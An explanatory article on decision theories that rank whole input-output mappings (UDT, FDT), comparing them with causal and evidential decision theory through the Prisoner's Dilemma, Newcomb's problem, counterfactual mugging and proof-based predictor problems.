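# Decision theories that choose input-output mappings, and how agents with different algorithms can cooperate

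## What does it mean to prescribe behaviour and not a procedure?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, ought to choose when it is unsure of the facts or of what others will do. The two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), rank the acts available at the moment of choice. Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Its second version, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to February 2010, instead ranks whole input-output mappings, which are complete lists of what the agent does for each input it might receive. Functional decision theory (FDT), described in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and selects the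 output that would turn out best.

A decision theory that chooses an input-output mapping doesn't specify the steps by which an agent reaches its output, so two agents with quite different algorithms can satisfy the same theory. This raises the question of whether two such agents could cooperate in a game where both would defect under the usual analysis.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

That game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the prison story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's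 Dilemma* entry. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and they replace the sentences with numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's payoff comes first in each cell. The four numbers have traditional names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting alone, the reward R = 3 for joint cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for joint defection and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma. These are the "conventional values" that Robert Axelrod used in a well-known computer tournament (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*).

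If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating for Row, meaning that it gives Row a better result whatever Column does. The same holds for Column. If both players follow dominance, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Neither is an outcome with one cooperator, who could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Joint defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in the game.

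In Axelrod's first tournament, each pair of programs played 200 rounds, so a program could answer a defection by defecting in the next round, as the winner, tit-for-tat, did. A one-shot game leaves no room for reward or retaliation, so whatever makes cooperation rational there must be something else, perhaps what each player knows about the other.

### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

CDT and EDT recommend different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been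 right 99% of the time.

Both theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities. CDT, in the form that Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, uses the probability that a state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act:

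- EDT: value of act A = sum over states s of P(s given A) × U(A and s)
- CDT: value of act A = sum over states s of P(if A were done, s would obtain) × U(A and s)

Take dollars as the measure of utility. For EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, and the sums are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so EDT recommends one box. For CDT the prediction lies in the past and nothing the agent does now can alter it. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. The second is larger by 1,000 for every value of q, and CDT recommends both boxes.

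The main argument for one-boxing is that people who do it usually leave richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry, CDT's defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality, because the one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind whatever the opaque box holds. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, even though the act remains irrational when the time comes. This is a sizeable concession, because it allows that the best disposition can lead to an act that isn't the best. It therefore matters a good deal whether a theory ranks dispositions or acts.

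Now suppose the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an exact copy of the agent. The copy reasons in the same way from the same considerations, the two do not communicate, and the agent knows all this. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3, because an agent that cooperates can be sure that its copy does too, and defecting is worth 1, so EDT recommends cooperation. CDT again begins with a fixed probability, q, that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + 1(1 − q), or 4q + 1, which is larger by q + 1 for any q. So two copies that follow CDT defect and get 1 each, while two that follow EDT cooperate and get 3 each.

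Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. One way to predict what an agent will do is to put a replica of it in the same predicament and watch. The other prisoner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one, and even a poor replica is enough to make the two theories disagree. If defecting earns the agent a thousand dollars and the other prisoner's cooperation earns it a million, EDT favours cooperation when the agent thinks the other's choice will match its own with a probability above 0.5005. The threshold is higher with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the probability of a match is m, the expected payoff is 3m for cooperation and m + 5(1 − m) for defection, so EDT favours cooperation only when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

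Lewis sided with CDT and held that a prisoner should defect no matter how alike the two prisoners are. But he also noted in the paper that a replica need not be the same kind of thing as the original. It could be, for example, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, as long as it decides as the original does.

### One table, many programs

"Deciding as the original does" can mean giving the same answers or reaching them in the same way. To see the difference, suppose that before a Prisoner's Dilemma each player receives a card with the same whole number n from 1 to 8 on it. The number doesn't affect the payoffs. Here are three programs that take n as input and return a move.

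```
def adder(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        total = total + k
    return "cooperate" if total % 2 == 0 else "defect"
```

def divider(n):
    return "cooperate" if n % 4 in (0, 3) else "defect"

def exception(n):
    return "cooperate" if n == 6 else divider(n)
```

Adder sums the numbers from 1 to n one at a time and cooperates if the total is even. Divider does no adding. It divides n by 4 and cooperates if the remainder is 0 or 3. Exception copies Divider except on the number 6, where it cooperates. With C for cooperate and D for defect, their behaviour is:

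| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Divider | D | D | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Exception | D | D | C | C | D | **C** | C | C |

The first two rows would agree however far we extended the table, because the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2, which is even exactly when 4 divides n or n + 1, the condition Divider checks. Each row is an input-output mapping, also called a policy, which is a function that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. The code is the decision procedure. Adder and Divider have different procedures but the same mapping. Exception has a different mapping, though its code is nearly the same as Divider's. Similarity in code is therefore a poor guide to similarity in behaviour.

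With eight inputs and two moves there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mappings, and infinitely many programs implement each one. A theory that prescribes only the mapping picks one of the 256, or several if some tie for best. This determines what the agent does on every card, including cards that are never dealt. It doesn't determine whether the agent adds, divides or looks the answer up in a stored list, how long it takes, or whether it does anything we would call deliberating. Adder and Divider therefore comply with such a theory to the same degree.

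*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a formal statement of UDT in which a mapping is a function f from a set X of inputs to a set Y of outputs. The agent finds the f with the highest expected utility and, on receiving an input x, returns f(x). To find f, the agent needs probabilities for what would happen under each candidate mapping, and these come from a component called "mathematical intuition". McAllister specifies what the component takes in and requires its probabilities to sum to one but, like Dai's original, does not specify how it works inside. McAllister also points out that an agent that remembers the best mapping has no more expected-utility calculations to do. From then on it works as a lookup table and behaves no worse than before.

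CDT and EDT also prescribe behaviour rather than a procedure. Each ranks acts by a formula, but an agent could arrive at the top-ranked act by calculation, habit or luck. As applied in the sums above, CDT and EDT rank the acts available in the situation at hand, while the second version of UDT ranks entire rows of the table.

How finely to divide the options depends partly on the purpose. A blog post, *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), recasts FDT as a search over programs. Adder and Divider would be two candidates in that search, but only one in a search over mappings. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, represents an agent's algorithm as a mathematical function and notes in passing that some purposes require a finer notion, on which several algorithms can share the same input-output pairs. The finer notion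 makes no difference as long as the rest of the world responds only to what the agent does, but it starts to matter once somebody can read the agent's code.

### Two ways for different programs to cooperate

One way two players running different programs might cooperate is through a logical link between their outputs. Dai's post describes a program S that is choosing its output, and a different subroutine elsewhere in the world, S′, that always returns what S returns on the same input. The two don't communicate, but if S outputs "cooperate", it follows logically that S′ does too, and Dai counts this among the consequences of S's choice. The link may also be partial, with S′ matching S on only some inputs, as Exception matches Divider on seven cards out of eight. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Even if their designs differ, both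 will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 as long as they work.

A link by itself does not produce cooperation. Adder and Divider always match, but on half the cards both defect and get 1 each. The link removes the two cells of the payoff table in which the players' choices differ, leaving 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting. For this to help, the players must choose with some regard to the payoffs, know about the link and let it affect their choice. The last condition is contested. A follower of CDT can accept that the two outputs are certain to match and still defect, as Lewis did, on the grounds that neither output causes the other. A follower of FDT takes the match into account when imagining what would happen if the function gave a different answer. A near match does not rule out unequal payoffs. On card 6, Exception cooperates and gets 0, while Adder defects and gets 5.

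The other way is inspection, in which each program receives the other's source code as input and chooses its move based on what it finds. Game theorists study this arrangement under the name "program equilibrium". The programs don't have to resemble each other. One can be written to cooperate only if it establishes that the other will cooperate, and a player who submits a defecting program against it no longer gets 5. The inputs are now opponents, so the table has a column for every program the agent might meet.

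The difficulty is working out what the other program will do. The LessWrong post *Decision Theories* describes a hypothetical "inference module" that takes another program's source code and tries to deduce its output. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the halting problem each imply that no such module can succeed on every program. A program that relies on inspection therefore also needs a rule for what to do when it cannot deduce the other program's output.

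## How does an agent choose a whole input-output mapping?

In the first version of updateless decision theory, UDT1, the agent looks for the best output for the one input it has received. Dai assumed that these separate choices would together produce the best mapping, but then found a case in which they didn't. Dai therefore wrote a second version, UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole mapping.

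### The 2009 algorithm

*Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program, S. S receives a string X, which contains all of the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y, which is its decision. The world is also a program, with S as a subroutine, so S's output affects how the rest of the world program runs. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in works with a list of candidate world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on.

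The agent's preferences are represented by a utility function U over execution histories, which are full records of what programs do when they run. U takes the histories of all the programs together, written E, so how much the agent cares about an event in one world can depend on what happens in another. Most examples need only a probability for each program and a utility for each history.

In McAllister's notation, UDT1 handles an input X in four steps:

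1. List the possible outputs Y.
2. For each Y, give every combination of histories E a probability M(X, Y, E), on the supposition that S returns Y when it receives X.
3. Compute EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E), summing over all E.
4. Return the Y with the highest total.

M, the "mathematical intuition", has to reflect both direct calls to S and logical links to it, such as an accurate prediction of S's output. Step 2 also supposes something mathematically false for every Y except the one S returns, and how to reason from such a supposition is a separate problem.

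A UDT1 agent uses X only to work out which parts of the world programs its output will affect. None of the four steps updates the probabilities of those programs (P₁, P₂ and so on) based on X, which is why the theory is called updateless. Under CDT and EDT, an agent first conditions on what it has observed and then ranks its acts.

### Counterfactual mugging

The difference shows up in a problem called counterfactual mugging, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Vladimir Nesov. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, so Omega asks for the money.

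Dai writes the situation as a short world program, in which the agent starts with $100. In simplified form it is:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and agent("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(agent, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

If utility equals the final balance and Omega predicts perfectly, the two possible outputs compare as follows:

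| Output on heads | Balance if heads | Balance if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

UDT1 therefore pays. An agent that conditions on heads considers only the first column of balances, where refusing is better by $100.

Omega can be a poor predictor without changing the answer. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if the agent refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than 0.01.

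An agent whose input is "heads" still has to include the tails case in its calculations, even though the world program never runs the agent on "heads" in that case. Dai lets the agent leave out such a case only if it is also logically independent of the agent's output. The tails case isn't, because Omega's prediction depends on that output.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they have seen heads, though both would have committed to paying earlier. An EDT agent would commit at any time before it sees the coin, but a CDT agent would do so only before Omega has examined the agent, since after that nothing it does can cause a different prediction. A UDT1 agent pays without a prior commitment, although philosophers dispute whether paying is rational once the agent knows the coin landed heads.

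Omega is far-fetched, but *Embedded Agency* describes an equivalent card game between two players, Alice and Bob, in which Bob only needs to know how Alice plays. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, showing it brings p down to 0 and she loses nothing, so an Alice who thinks only about the card in her hand shows it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she'll lose a dollar every time she draws one, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 every time and she loses 25 cents.

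An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its outputs vary with its inputs. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The input is the list of colours drawn so far. The mapping with the best average score returns the share of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red draw. Bayesian updating gives the same numbers. The agent could approximate them by searching over mappings. Dai suggested generating random functions from draw histories to predictions and scoring each one over all possible draw orders.

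### Where separate choices go wrong

Now suppose that an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said after the opposite result, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. There are four mappings:

| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Payment | Could changing one answer raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
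| $10 | $10 | $10 | No |
| $10 | $20 | $0 | Yes |
| $20 | $10 | $0 | Yes |
| $20 | $20 | $20 | No |

A UDT1 agent that sees heads compares two answers rather than these four rows. To compare them, it needs a probability for what it would have said on tails. Suppose M assigns probability p to "$10" on tails, whatever the agent says on heads. Asking for $10 is then worth 10p and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − p), so $10 is better when p is above 2/3. If p is 0.9, the agent expects $9 from asking for $10 and $2 from asking for $20. If it reasons the same way on tails, it asks for $10 in both cases. It correctly expected to say "$10" on tails, but it gets $10 when it could have had $20. A second UDT1 agent, whose M assigns probability 1 to the two answers matching, compares $10 with $20 and asks for $20.

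Assuming a perfect match doesn't always help, though. In the case that led Dai to revise the theory, two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each answers A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they agree, and both copies care about the total. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will give the same answer because it runs the same program, copy 1 expects to get nothing from either answer. Copy 2 reasons the same way, and if both break the tie alphabetically, both say A and get nothing.

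UDT1 can succeed here if M makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will say B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will say A. Both beliefs then come true. But the reverse pair of beliefs would work just as well, and UDT1 has no rule for choosing between the two pairs. Anyone who could choose M after seeing the problem could make the agent give any answer, including the worst one.

UDT1.1 has the agent evaluate a mapping f in place of a single output. M now takes f and E as its arguments, and the formula becomes

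EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The agent first finds the best mapping, f*, and only then uses its input, X, to look up f*(X). A comment under Dai's 2009 post had already described a similar procedure, in which the agent's creator, given enough time, would fill in a giant lookup table with the best output for every input, and the agent would return the entry for X.

In the coin game, the mapping that answers "$20" both times ranks highest, and the agent doesn't need to guess the other answer because f includes it. In the game with numbered copies, two mappings tie at a total of $20: (1→A, 2→B) and (1→B, 2→A). If both copies choose the mapping that comes first alphabetically, copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B, and they collect the $20.

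This relies on the copies sharing a tie-breaking rule. Suppose copy 2 is replaced by a different program that also follows UDT1.1 but breaks ties in reverse alphabetical order. Copy 1 chooses 1→A, 2→B and says A. The other program chooses 1→B, 2→A and, having received the number 2, also says A. They get nothing, even though each chose one of the best mappings. Dai presented the revision as a fix for agents with the same source code and preferences, which excludes programs with different algorithms even if they have the same goals.

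### The size of the search

An agent with |Y| possible outputs and |X| possible inputs has |Y|^|X| mappings to compare, because it can pair each input with any output. The number of inputs also grows quickly, because each input contains the agent's whole memory. For example, an agent that sees one new bit at each step and answers yes or no can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different inputs over three steps, which makes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 mappings. Over ten steps it can face 2,046 inputs, and the number of mappings has 616 digits.

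If memory is unlimited, there are infinitely many mappings and perhaps no best one, as when the payoff is whatever number the agent names. UDT1.1 is easier to defend as a definition of the best decision than as a program to run. A real agent could only approximate that decision.

In general, an agent can't be sure of finding the best mapping unless it checks every one. For any mapping, someone could design a world that rewards only that mapping and punishes all the others, so an agent that skips some mappings might miss the only good one. A practical version has to assume that the world isn't like this, or settle for a mapping that is hard to improve but may not be the best.

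*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working agent that searches over policies. The agent divides the range of possible policies into a finite set of candidates. At every step it computes each candidate's expected reward and draws an action from the best one. It does this in Newcomb-like environments too, where the reward depends on the policy itself. Unlike UDT1.1, it judges a policy by the worst environment it considers possible. It also updates its beliefs after each observation and chooses a policy again, whereas a UDT1.1 agent would keep its original mapping.

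### Locally best outputs and the best mapping

The table for the coin game also shows how UDT1 and UDT1.1 are related. The agent-that-sees-heads and the agent-that-sees-tails can be treated as two players on a team who share one payoff. A mapping is then a pair of strategies, and it is a Nash equilibrium if changing only one answer cannot raise the payoff. The best mapping is always an equilibrium, since no change can raise its payoff. Answering "$10" both times is also an equilibrium, because changing only one answer reduces the payment to zero. UDT1 can therefore settle on this mapping even though it is not the best one.

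Jessica Taylor's post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* covers problems in which the agent acts on its current observation alone. SIA, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to worlds where the agent faces its present situation more often. The post proves that a CDT agent using SIA probabilities would have no reason to depart from a globally best policy. Such an agent may also have no reason to depart from a policy that is not globally best.

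Choosing one action at a time can fail, as it does for a driver who passes two identical-looking exits and can't remember whether one has already gone by. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 1 − p + 2p², which is highest at p = 1. But if the driver's policy is always to leave, the driver can be sure that this is the first exit, and that continuing would only lead to leaving at the second for a payoff of 0. Always leaving therefore looks right when the driver judges one exit at a time, even though it earns half as much as always continuing.

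Act-by-act reasoning can sometimes support the best policy if the agent has suitable beliefs about where it is located. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the possibility that an agent in Newcomb's problem is a simulation run by the predictor. If the agent gives this a probability of one half, CDT favours one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The paper extends the idea to problems where other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy through some function. When that function is smooth, some beliefs about where the agent is located make every best policy acceptable to CDT. When it has jumps, as it does if a predictor fills the box only when the agent's probability of one-boxing passes some cut-off, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs of this sort achieve this.

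Choosing each output separately can cause trouble even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose an experimenter privately tells each of two players which of two buttons to press. Both players get $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing otherwise. Obeying is best whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to obey. Yet a version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove may fail to reach it. A player told to press button 1 would need to prove something like "if everyone told to press button 1 does so, we get $500", and this doesn't follow, because the other player may have heard a different instruction. The $500 payoff does follow from the mapping "obey every instruction", which UDT1.1 considers.

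In all these games the players want the same thing, so the best combination of mappings is an equilibrium. A player who expects the others to follow it has no reason to deviate, even if the players run different code. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the two players value the same outcome differently. Ranking whole mappings coordinates an agent's own choices across its possible inputs, but it leads to cooperation with another agent only if M links the other agent's move to the mapping the first agent chooses.

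### What Dai left unsolved

Dai named two open problems in the 2009 post. One was how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, which is what M is for. The other was how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. Dai also called expected utility a placeholder until someone understands mathematical uncertainty better. The post made both problems harder by proposing as a default that every mathematical structure might physically exist. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics.

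Some later work avoids part of the difficulty by having the agent evaluate single actions again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its surroundings, and that conditions its predictions on one action at a time, as in EDT. Its beliefs about itself are tied to its beliefs about other agents that function similarly, so its choice is evidence about theirs. This framework captures some of the ideas behind FDT without needing logical counterfactuals. But conditioning on single actions doesn't by itself rule out the $10 equilibrium in the coin game.

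*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* challenges the assumption that an updateless agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. "Tiling" concerns whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its current way of making decisions. Instead of requiring an assumption about the agent's joint choices to hold exactly, the paper allows a gap that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. To reach the globally best result, the agent must also explore its environment.

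Another difficulty, related to the need to explore, is that the prior has to contain so much. A UDT1.1 agent evaluates every mapping by the beliefs it started with. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent must be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self can't know enough to make all the decisions. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) similarly objects that UDT works well on well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability but "in some senses, does not learn". The proposals it collects let some of the agent's probabilities change without a full update on the evidence.

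## When does it matter how an agent decides, and not only what it does?

UDT1.1 ranks input-output mappings by their results, regardless of how the agent computes its outputs. This is a good way to judge an agent only if its results depend on its mapping alone. *Fair problem class*, a LessWrong wiki page, calls a problem fair when payoffs depend on agents' choices and policies and not directly on their algorithms. Two programs with the same mapping, such as Adder and Divider, would therefore get the same payoff in any fair problem.

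### What the payoff may depend on

Theories differ in how much of an agent's behaviour they allow to affect the payoff:

| The payoff depends on | Example | Theory that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| The act the agent performs | Choosing between two cash prizes | CDT |
| The agent's output for the input it actually receives | Newcomb's problem | Timeless decision theory (TDT) |
| The agent's outputs for all inputs | Counterfactual mugging | UDT1.1 |

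Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a problem "action-determined" if the outcome depends only on the agent's act, and grants that no theory beats CDT on such problems. Newcomb's problem isn't action-determined. An agent that the predictor correctly judged to be a one-boxer gets $1,001,000 if it takes both boxes by accident, while a deliberate two-boxer gets $1,000 for the same act. TDT, the forerunner of FDT, treats the decision as the output of a computation that a predictor can also work out, so the theory takes the prediction into account.

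According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, TDT in its original form suits problems where the agent's payoff depends only on what it does with the input it actually receives. Updateless theories also suit problems where the payoff depends on what the agent would have done with other inputs. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega pays an agent on tails for what it would have done on heads. The version of FDT that its proponents prefer also chooses a whole input-output mapping, so it suits these problems too.

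EDT has no row in the table because it can choose badly even when only the act matters. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, against 10% of those who don't. But a gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew, and chewing protects people. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. A simple EDT agent avoids gum because chewing would be evidence that it carries the gene. Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent already has this evidence from its urge to chew, so the choice itself adds none.

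Yudkowsky uses an agent called Randy to explain why CDT falls short in Newcomb's problem. Randy can press a brown button for $1,000 or an orange one for $10,000, but the orange button also cancels a payment of $1,000,000 due later in the week. If Randy doesn't consider the cancelled payment, he presses orange and ends up $991,000 worse off than if he had pressed brown. On Yudkowsky's account, a CDT agent facing Newcomb's predictor makes a similar omission. The kind of decision the agent makes affects the prediction, but the agent doesn't let this influence its choice.

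One objection is that only the effects of acts should count. On this view, being paid by a predictor for a disposition is no more a sign of choosing well than being paid for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. The rescue would cost a selfish driver $20, and he makes the trip only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay him $100 afterwards. The hitchhiker can't lie convincingly, so if he wouldn't pay once he got home, the driver leaves him in the desert. The driver isn't trying to reward irrationality and doesn't care how the hitchhiker decides, only whether he'll get the money.

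Schwarz, a critic of FDT, does not accept that payoffs measure rationality. Like CDT's defenders, Schwarz considers two-boxing rational in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent, although one-boxers leave with more money. On this view, an irrational choice can earn more than a rational one even in a fair problem.

The way an agent decides can also limit which mapping it ends up with. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn the value of each action from the rewards they receive, in settings where the rewards depend directly on the policy. They proved that such an agent can settle on a policy only if every action it takes is optimal given that policy. With an accurate predictor, the agent therefore can't settle on one-boxing, even though one-boxing pays more than two-boxing. If its policy is to one-box, the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes would bring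 another $1,000.

### Prizes and penalties for the procedure

In some problems, agents with the same mapping receive different payoffs. Suppose a judge reads each program's source code as one long number and pays a dollar if the number is prime. Adder might win the dollar while Divider gets nothing. Neither program's output affects the payment, so a decision theory can only rank all the available choices equally.

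*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) gives a harsher example, in which a powerful being destroys any agent it judges to be using a particular decision theory. In a case from *Fair problem class*, the payoff depends on both the choice and the reason for it. An agent that picks X over Y gets $10 if it did so because X comes before Y in the alphabet, and nothing if it did so for the money.

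The argument for setting these cases aside is that anyone can invent one against any theory. A judge who destroys FDT agents could just as well destroy CDT agents, so no theory can do best against every possible judge. An agent's losses to such a judge also don't reflect the quality of its choices, since a different choice wouldn't have saved it.

A comment under *Example decision theory problem*, a LessWrong post, proposes to exclude such cases by definition. Under this definition, a decision theory takes a description of the world and returns a strategy, and the world receives only the strategy. A judge could not reward an agent for having prime source code, because the judge would never see the code.

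How an agent decides can matter because real agents run inside the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* treats an agent as a physical system made of parts, like everything around it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) mentions an agent that might overheat when an action requires a lot of computation. Two such agents could have the same input-output mapping but fare differently because one runs hotter, even if no judge examines their code.

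The definition of fairness also counts some problems as fair that seem unfair. Suppose a judge runs a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on the choice, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might not. Comparing FDT's result here with CDT's result against a copy of a CDT agent seems more even-handed, but it's unclear how to find the matching problem in general.

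### Agent Simulates Predictor

According to Yudkowsky, if the payoff depends only on what an agent decides, it should not matter when the agent decides. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the length and order of the agent's reasoning do matter. He distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Dai and others had discussed.

The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, and relies on a general understanding of its decision theory and computing power. The problem unfolds as follows:

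1. The agent simulates the predictor to find out whether the opaque box is full.
2. The agent now treats the contents as certain, whichever choice it considers. Taking both boxes therefore looks better by $1,000.
3. The predictor can't follow the simulation in detail, but it can tell that the agent will take both boxes whatever the simulation shows. It leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

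An agent too weak to run the simulation could do better. If it one-boxed, and the predictor could work this out, it would get $1,000,000.

An agent's payoff can depend on more than its input-output mapping. Suppose two programs both one-box in Newcomb's problem, but one answers immediately and the other first runs a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The predictor can verify that the quick program will one-box, so it fills the box. If the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it can't determine what a program will do, the slow program gets nothing, even though its output is the same.

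Vladimir Slepnev's formal version uses proofs instead of simulation. The agent examines all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. The predictor examines proofs only up to a much smaller length N, but has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

The predictor knows that the agent will prove that the opaque box holds some amount X. The agent will therefore also prove that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + 1,000. To one-box, it would also have to prove that one-boxing yields more than X + 1,000. If it then did one-box, its proofs would contradict each other, which the extra axiom rules out. The predictor therefore concludes, without knowing X, that the agent will two-box.

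A comment under *Example decision theory problem* calls the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage. Without it, the predictor would find no proof. If the agent had a matching axiom about the predictor, both systems would be inconsistent.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses two proof systems to show that stronger axioms can help the agent. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest ($1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing), looking for a proof that some action yields that payoff, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box.

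| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | Agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All proofs in PA | Agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

If the predictor uses PA, an agent that uses ZFC can prove that it one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. From this it proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it finds no proof that any action yields more, so it one-boxes. The result is different if the agent searches all of PA and the predictor runs a limited search in ZFC. The agent can retrace the predictor's search and work out what is in the box. But PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't trust the predictor's reasoning, and it takes both boxes.

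### Repairs and their costs

One proposed fix is for the agent to choose its policy before it has computed much. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes a "logically updateless" agent that commits so early in its reasoning that even a predictor with little computing power can work out what it will do. In Drescher's problem, this agent would commit to one-boxing before running the simulation and would get the million.

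The drawback of committing early is that the agent must choose without knowing what the other player will do. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the agent is a powerful predictor can write 9, and the agent, having predicted this, does best to write 1. If the agent instead committed to 5 and the human knew it, the human's best answer would be 5. But if the human wrote 9 regardless, the committed agent would get nothing, while an agent that predicted the human's number before choosing its own would get $1.

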